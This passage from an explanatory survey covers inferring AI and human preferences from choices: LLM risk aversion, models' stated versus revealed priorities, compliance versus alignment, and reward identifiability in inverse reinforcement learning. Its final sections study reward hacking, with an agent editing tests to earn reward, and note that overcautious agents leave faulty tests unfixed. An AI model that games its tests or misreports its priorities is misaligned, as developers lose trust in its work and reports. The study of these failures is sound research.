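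In Buchanan and Foster's data, favouring a position affects models' choices between different portfolios, although they argue that it decides the answer only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. The seven open-weight models never picked the same position in both orders in 1,260 pairs of questions where one portfolio was clearly better. They did so in 14 per cent of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs where the portfolios were about equally good. Clear-cut questions reveal nothing about a model's attitude to risk, so the position effect appears in the questions needed to measure it.

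To measure that attitude, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between a return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, the first model's fitted utility favours the riskier portfolio and the second's favours the safer one.

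The formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' scores on menus that Buchanan and Foster selected to be informative, and 48 to 71 per cent on randomly drawn menus. The estimates of β were similar on both. Rewording the question could change β much more. Across three wordings, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for Gemma 4, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.0002. Llama's estimate therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model, since its range across wordings is about as wide as the range across all twelve models.

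Asking four of the models to reason before answering did not make them more stable. The position effect grew in all four, and Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050.

As a check, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula, with β set to 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. From the copies' choices on new menus, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. These estimates differ from the set values by more than the reported standard errors would suggest, but by too little to matter in practice. The method can therefore recover a known objective of this form, but the check doesn't show that a copy without this training has one.

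### Preferences about the world

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences by asking models to compare outcomes as different as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, then fitting utilities to the answers. *Revealed Rationality* reports that they found larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility, but that some of the revealed goals were unappealing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later found substantial incoherence when they varied the questions, so researchers still dispute how coherent these values are.

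Even if a model's answers to such questions rank descriptions of outcomes with perfect coherence, the model may not act on that ranking. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead inferred preferences from models' decisions and checked them against the models' statements about themselves.

### Can a model state the preferences that its decisions imply?

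Yamin and colleagues gave four models patient details in four diagnostic tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model how likely the illness was.

They then estimated which costs for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the decisions. Suppose a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm, and a deferral half as much as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and ½ for deferring. The model should diagnose the illness when p is above ½, rule it out when p is below ⅛, and otherwise defer. An analyst can infer the ratios between the costs from the probabilities at which the decisions change.

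Inferring how a model weighs different errors from its decisions requires knowing the probabilities it acts on. Suppose a model can't defer and starts to diagnose illness when it reports a probability of 0.2. Its decisions would imply that a missed illness is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reported 0.2 when its decisions reflected a probability of 0.5, the true ratio would be 1. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random errors of about 10 per cent to the reported probabilities changed the median ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. Adding random errors can't reveal a systematic difference between the probabilities a model reports and those it acts on.

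The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one under three sets of costs:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

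The models described their own priorities badly, tending to claim that a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The fitted costs had an advantage over the models' own descriptions because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, so a match there is little evidence about the other costs, since a deferral cost near zero reproduces that behaviour whatever they are.

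For the last column, the researchers put the model's own earlier estimate of the probability into the prompt. The model gained no new evidence about the patient, but it became more consistent and deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs therefore depend on whether the prompt includes a probability.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

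The fitted costs gave a moderately good forecast of how much these instructions would help. Predictions that assumed a model would adopt the requested costs exactly had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91, but this explains the improvements afterwards rather than predicting them. The researchers also gave the models accurate probabilities to correct their beliefs, but this changed the models' apparent preferences too. Predictions that assumed the costs would stay the same had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements.

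### Training for consistency without labels

If developers can measure inconsistency, they could train models to reduce it, as Isaiah Andrews proposes in *Revealed Rationality*. He starts from *representation theorems*, such as Afriat's, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain conditions exactly when some objective, or some set of beliefs, can explain it. A developer can check these conditions using the model's answers to invented problems, without human feedback or correct answers, and turn the size of any violation into a penalty. Andrews describes three such penalties.

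The first applies to probabilities and uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Someone who trades at these prices can sell half a bet on each, taking in 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The seller then pays out 0.5 on exactly one of the bets, making 0.05 whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee with bets of total size 1, which here is 0.05. It is zero if the model answers 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.01 and 0.99.

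The second penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index for purchases. The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if two bundles cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from continuous distributions prevents this with probability one, provided the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. The second condition fails if the model's earlier answers are in its context.

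The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using Echenique and Saito's condition for subjective expected utility. The condition is relaxed so that one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by a number e. The penalty is 1 minus the highest e at which the choices pass. The buyer in an earlier section bought 3 rain claims and 2 sun claims, then 5 and 6. Her choices conflict only if 3 counts as larger than 2 and 6 counts as larger than 5. When e falls to 5/6, 6 no longer counts as larger than 5, so her penalty is 1/6. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this kind of test to language models.

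Andrews warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs or aims. A diagnostic model that treated a false alarm as a hundred times worse than a missed illness could score perfectly, and so could a model that always put 50 points in each account. Training on the penalty alone would not favor a better rule over these. Andrews therefore wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals. He reports no experiment in which training a language model on the penalties improved its decisions.

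### Separating a model's preferences from its user's

When a model chooses for someone else, its choices may reflect that person's preferences, its own or both. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the choices as a mixture. With probability α, the agent chooses as its user (the *principal*) would, and otherwise it follows its own preferences. If u and v are the two utility functions, with positive values, the probability that it picks option x from menu S is

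α u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the totals over the menu. Suleymanov calls α *compliance* and the similarity of u and v *alignment*. An agent can be compliant without being aligned, in which case a small fall in compliance could do a lot of harm.

In an example adapted from his paper, the principal's utilities for tea, coffee and water are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, the agent's are 1 : 2 : 3, and α is ½:

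| Menu | Drink | Principal | Agent choosing for her | Agent's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Tea | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| All three | Coffee | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | Water | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tea and coffee | Tea | 3/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 |
| Tea and coffee | Coffee | 2/5 | 8/15 | 2/3 |

An analyst who sees both the principal's and the agent's choices can work out everything else. The principal picks tea and coffee in the ratio 3 : 2 from both menus. The agent picks them equally often from the full menu, but in the ratio 7 : 8 when water is missing. No single utility function of this kind could produce that change, so the agent must be mixing two. Suleymanov derives a formula that gives α from the size of the change, and here α is ½. Subtracting the principal's share from the agent's choices then leaves the last column, which gives the agent's own utilities.

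The method works whenever the agent's choices differ from the principal's. If their choices are identical, the agent may share the principal's preferences, or it may have different preferences and always defer to hers. Højmark and colleagues faced a similar problem with models that please their graders, and solved it by changing what the models believed.

An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can recover the two utility functions if there are at least four options, apart from exceptional cases. But the analyst can't tell which function belongs to whom, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same choices. The analyst can still measure how far the two sets of preferences differ, but needs more information to identify the principal's, such as knowing that the agent follows her more than half the time.

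Both results assume that the mixture model is correct. In that model, a change in the odds between two options when a third appears is evidence of a second set of preferences. Buchanan and Foster found such changes in all twelve of their language models, though none was choosing for a principal with stated preferences. They suspect the changes are linked to sensitivity to position. An analyst could therefore mistake a reaction to the menu's layout for a hidden aim. Comparing the choices with the principal's gives some protection, because every pair of options whose odds change must give the same value of α.

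## Which added data or assumptions narrow the candidates, and what if an assumption is false?

Data from a changed environment can often shrink the candidate set when more data of the same kind can't. In the program repair example, exact scores of all four trajectories left two numbers undetermined. We could move any amount x from the second steps in sA to command a, and any amount y from the second steps in sB to command b. Now suppose the evaluator also scores some repairs made after the software update, when a writes the patch and leads to sB, and b writes the general fix and leads to sA.

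| Trajectory after the swap | Return under the old candidates | Score if only the finished program matters |
|---|---|---|
| a, then check | 3 + x − y | 2 |
| a, then submit | 1 + x − y | 0 |
| b, then check | 2 − x + y | 3 |
| b, then submit | −x + y | 1 |

The first new score gives x − y = −1, which leaves one free number instead of two. If we call it z, the reward is z for either command, 3 − z and 1 − z for checking and submitting in sA, and 2 − z and −z for the same actions in sB. We can now only move a constant between the first step and the second. This doesn't change any repair's total reward in either environment, because every repair has exactly one first step and one second step. It would matter if the agent could stop after the first command, and the score of one such repair would determine z.

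We can use the other three scores to test our unstated assumption that the evaluator's objective was the same before and after the update. If the evaluator had become more lenient and added 1 to every score, the first row would give x − y = 0 and the third would give x − y = −2, so no candidate would fit.

### Watching agents in different circumstances

Behaviour in a second setting can narrow the candidates in the same way. The noisy repair agent wrote the general fix 73 per cent of the time, whether it got a reward of 1 for writing it or got all its reward at the end. Suppose a second agent has the same rewards and temperature but values the second step half as much (γ = 0.5). If the reward of 1 comes with the first step, this agent also writes the general fix 73 per cent of the time. If all the reward comes at the end, the general fix's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the agent writes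 it 62 per cent of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two entropy-regularised agents share a reward function, and their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, their policies identify it up to a constant added to every step. Each agent has one unknown value for each state, so with n states and k actions there are 2n unknowns and nk equations. If the equations have no solution, the agents do not share a reward function.

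In a numerical example with ten states and five actions, rewards fitted to the policy of one agent with discount factor γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but differed from the true rewards. Fitting rewards to both this policy and that of an agent with γ = 0.25 recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an analyst can check before observing any behavior. For each action, let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors, and I the identity matrix. Put I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward function is identified up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix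 has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it has 2n − 1 linearly independent rows. On a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray, changing how often they did so, or changing only the discount factor, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

Observing more agents can't identify the reward function if the state includes something that none of them can influence, such as the wind. A bonus for every windy day adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best and can't be inferred from behaviour. In an experiment on a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward function, but observing four agents facing different winds was enough to find an optimal policy for new winds. They prove that the observed agents are enough to find an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when observing another agent there would not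 narrow the candidates further.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues assume that the task has a fixed length and a known final reward, and that the reward for an action is the same at every step. The change in the agent's behaviour as the end approaches can then identify the rewards up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and by sufficiently varied routes. The repair task doesn't meet these conditions because the agent never returns to s1.

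### Choosing the tasks

An experimenter who can design the tasks needs only a few of them to narrow down a person's rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 for being in each state, and let the experimenter add a known reward to it. The person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. If she stays when the experimenter adds −0.3 but leaves when the added reward is −0.5, her reward for that state is between 0.3 and 0.5.

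Each demonstration halves the range, so ten are enough to find the reward to within 0.001. The experimenter can search for every state's reward at once, so adding states doesn't require more demonstrations. The known rewards also fix the scale, which optimal behaviour alone never does.

Usually the learner has to take the tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues then have it propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner acts on the centre of an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates, and each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards, the number of corrections is at most

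2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

however many tasks there are. For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065.

A learner that needs few corrections may still not know the rewards. If the person sets the same task every day, the learner can copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake, without ruling out most of the candidates.

### Assumptions that take the place of data

Often there is no second environment to observe, and the analyst has to narrow the candidates by assumption.

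| Assumption | What it settles | Could data refute it? | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is a weighted sum of known features | The weights, if the features vary independently enough | Yes, with more independent scores than weights | A missing feature that always accompanies a listed one |
| The reward depends only on the state | The rewards up to a constant, in many environments | Yes | An agent that likes a particular button |
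| The discount factor is known | How to weigh later rewards against earlier ones | Only with other restrictions or a second environment | A bonus for entering a room that cancels the cost of leaving |
| The noise level is known | The scale of the rewards | Not from choices alone | An agent that becomes careless late in a task |
| Some rewards are more probable than others | A probability for each candidate | Not where candidates fit equally well | A preference for small rewards |

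Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can narrow the candidates. For example, we could assume that the return of a repair is one weight for a general fix plus another for checking. Scores of 3, 1, 2 and 0 then give weights of 1 and 2. Because there are four scores and only two weights, the scores could have been inconsistent with the assumption. Rolland and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulated firm whose productivity changes for reasons outside its control. Observing the firm in two environments gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly.

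If every general fix in the data also came with good documentation, the weight of 1 might belong to the documentation instead. Even a complete list of objectives can include a poor measure of one of them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collisions for a self-driving car. By that measure, a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone could score as badly as one that hits something.

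Shi and Knox find the weights by asking people to compare invented trajectories. They choose each question to split the remaining possible weights roughly in half. They count the lack of conflicting answers as an advantage, but it also means no answer could have shown the weighted sum to be wrong. To test the weighted sum, an analyst would have to ask some questions whose answers are already implied by earlier answers.

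*State-only rewards.* The earlier two-room test also works for a noisy agent. If it leaves each room 73 per cent of the time, no rewards that depend only on the room can explain its behaviour. Cao and colleagues give a general test and show when the rewards are identified. If each action leads to a known next state, the rewards are identified only if a chain of states connects every two states, and for each pair of neighbours in the chain there is some state from which the agent could have reached either one.

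An agent can pass this test even if the state-only assumption is false. Suppose a blue button always leads to the second room and a red one to the first, and the agent presses blue 73 per cent of the time in both rooms. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the state-only explanation is that the second room is worth 1.11 more than the first. But the agent may like blue, whichever room it leads to. If so, and someone swaps where the buttons lead, the agent will still favour blue, while the state-only model predicts a switch to red.

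Suppose we assume that the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, and a candidate adds a bonus of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so behaviour can't rule this candidate out. But if γ is actually 0.5, the candidate makes the detour worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4. A machine that adopted this candidate and acted with the correct discount factor would visit the room for no good reason.

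*A known noise level.* Assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred rewards if the true temperature is constant, but it can change the ranking of policies if the temperature varies within a task. Suppose the repair agent's temperature is 1 for its first choice and 4 for its second, when it is tired and checks its work only 62 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout will infer that checking is worth 0.5, and so will rank an unchecked general fix, with an inferred return of 1, above a checked patch, with an inferred return of 0.5. The true returns are 1 for the general fix and 2 for the checked patch.

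A prior over rewards can favour one of two candidates that fit the data equally well, but the data leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The earlier argument about simplicity concerned pairs of planners and rewards, but a prior can mislead even when we know the planner. If we favour small rewards by choosing the candidate with the smallest sum of squares, the original four scores give x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. After the swap, this candidate gives a return of about 2.67 for a followed by a check and 2.33 for b followed by a check, so it favours a, which is the wrong command if the evaluator cares only about the finished program. A prior that favours few non-zero rewards can't separate our original rewards from the end-only rewards, because both have three.

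### Errors in the model of the agent

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed model are harmless under two standards. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, and the weaker one requires only that it have the right optimal policies. Under the stricter standard, the only harmless error in either of the noisy models we have used is a wrong temperature, provided the temperature is the same in every state.

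By the second standard, the Boltzmann-rational model can tolerate much more. The agent may make mistakes according to any rule, provided that it takes each action at least some of the time and that the best actions in each state are the ones it takes most often.

This can fail for the commuter who chose between a direct road and a fork. Suppose the direct road is better by 0.5. An entropy-regularised commuter still drives to the fork on 55 per cent of days, so an analyst who uses the Boltzmann-rational model will conclude that the fork is better by about 0.19.

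An analyst who assumes that the agent is optimal has to treat even its errors as optimal actions. Our noisy repair agent takes each of the four trajectories some of the time, so the analyst has to conclude that all four are equally good.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the second standard. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the model could produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They had at first supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. The paper replaces the two standards with a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale, and is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

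Three examples show how a small error can grow:

- A bonus of 900 for entering a room and a charge of 1,000 for leaving it cancel if γ is 0.9. If γ is really 0.89, the detour is worth 10, and larger bonuses and charges would make it worth more.
- As in the earlier example of S′-redistribution, rewards of 5,001 for success and −4,999 for failure average 1 at a success rate of 50 per cent but 101 at 51 per cent.
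- If an agent takes an action once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, its policy changes by less than one percentage point, but the inferred shortfall of the action doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

As before, bounding the size of rewards would limit the harm in the first two examples. Restricting rewards to a narrower class can also help. If only one kind of step earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may be harmless.

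Experiments give some reason to keep improving the models of human behaviour. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrank as the models improved, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, most methods assume exponential discounting, but hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It allows reversals like the earlier one between 10 today and 11 tomorrow.

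Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on analysts who are wrong about which options an agent had, an error that can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that the testing tool was broken might conclude that the repair agent dislikes checking its work.

### Acting without choosing one candidate

Most methods pick one reward function from the candidate set and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to consider all the candidates and choose the option x that minimises

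max L(R, x),

where the maximum is over every candidate R, and L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x if R is the true reward function. When the choice is a policy, the loss can be its regret.

Suppose we have only the four original scores from the repair example, know that no step has a negative reward, and have to choose a command after the swap. Command b has a reward of y and submitting in sB has a reward of −y, so y must be 0. Similarly, x must lie between −1 and 0. If x is 0, checking after a returns 3 and checking after b returns 2. If x is −1, these returns are reversed. Choosing either command outright therefore risks a loss of 1, but choosing by a coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.5, whichever candidate is true.

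Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. Here it is 0.5, and one exact score from the new environment would reduce it to zero, so we can tell how much that score would help before collecting it.

Worst-case choice can be too cautious to be useful, because one far-fetched candidate can determine what we do. If we allow step rewards as low as −1 and as high as 3, x − y can be anywhere between −2 and 2. To minimize the worst-case loss, we then choose a with probability 5/8, but that loss still rises from 0.5 to about 1.9. With no limits on the rewards, the worst-case loss is unlimited for every choice, so the rule gives no guidance.

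Lazzati and Metelli accept that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large. In that case, they recommend collecting more feedback or, if that isn't possible, settling for a weaker guarantee. The rule remains just as cautious, but we can tell when the feedback is inadequate for the task. We would not notice this if we picked one candidate and trusted it. We could also minimise the average loss instead of the worst one, but we would then need a prior that we can't check against the data.

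### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Even when a developer writes down a reward function, it may not be the one she intends. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the stated reward function as evidence about the intended one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sums up the main assumption: a designer is likely to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment where the agent trains. We can write this as

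P(r | R) ∝ exp(β J_R(π_r)),

where r is the stated reward function, R is the intended one, and π_r is the policy that r leads to in training. J_R(π_r) is the value of that policy under R, and β measures how carefully the designer chose.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on projects where it can't edit the tests, with a reward of 1 for passing them all. The agent then gets a new project where it can edit them. If it pursues the reward as written, editing the tests earns 1 for certain, while an honest repair that works 60 per cent of the time earns 0.6 on average.

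The agent could instead treat the stated reward as evidence about whether the developer approves of editing tests. Since editing was impossible in training, she would have been equally likely to write the same reward whether or not she approved of editing, so the agent's beliefs about editing should not change. If it starts with a 90 per cent chance that editing is worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10, editing is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, and the honest repair is better.

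This example averages over the candidates, while the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* plans to avoid states whose rewards it is unsure of. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the robot's method made agents averse to risk in new situations and reduced *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns the stated reward in a way the designer didn't want.

The method depends on a prior and on its assumption about how the designer chose the reward function. If she copied it from another project, the agent will misjudge which situations she had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that, given the intended reward function, the stated one doesn't depend on the environment. The likelihood of a stated reward function would then be the same whatever environment the designer had worked in, so the agent couldn't discount what she wrote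 on the grounds that her environment had no option to edit tests.

Stated rewards from several environments can narrow the candidates further. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about a single intended reward function. If the developer also wrote a reward that penalised editing tests in a project where they were editable, the agent would learn something it could not have learned from her first reward.

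Inverse reward design can also be too cautious. Some tests are wrong, and an agent that never changes tests will leave those projects broken. The survey describes a remedy in which the system asks the user about the states where it is most uncertain. The developer could then say in one sentence whether the agent may correct a faulty test. Scored repairs from the original projects would not show this, no matter how many there were.
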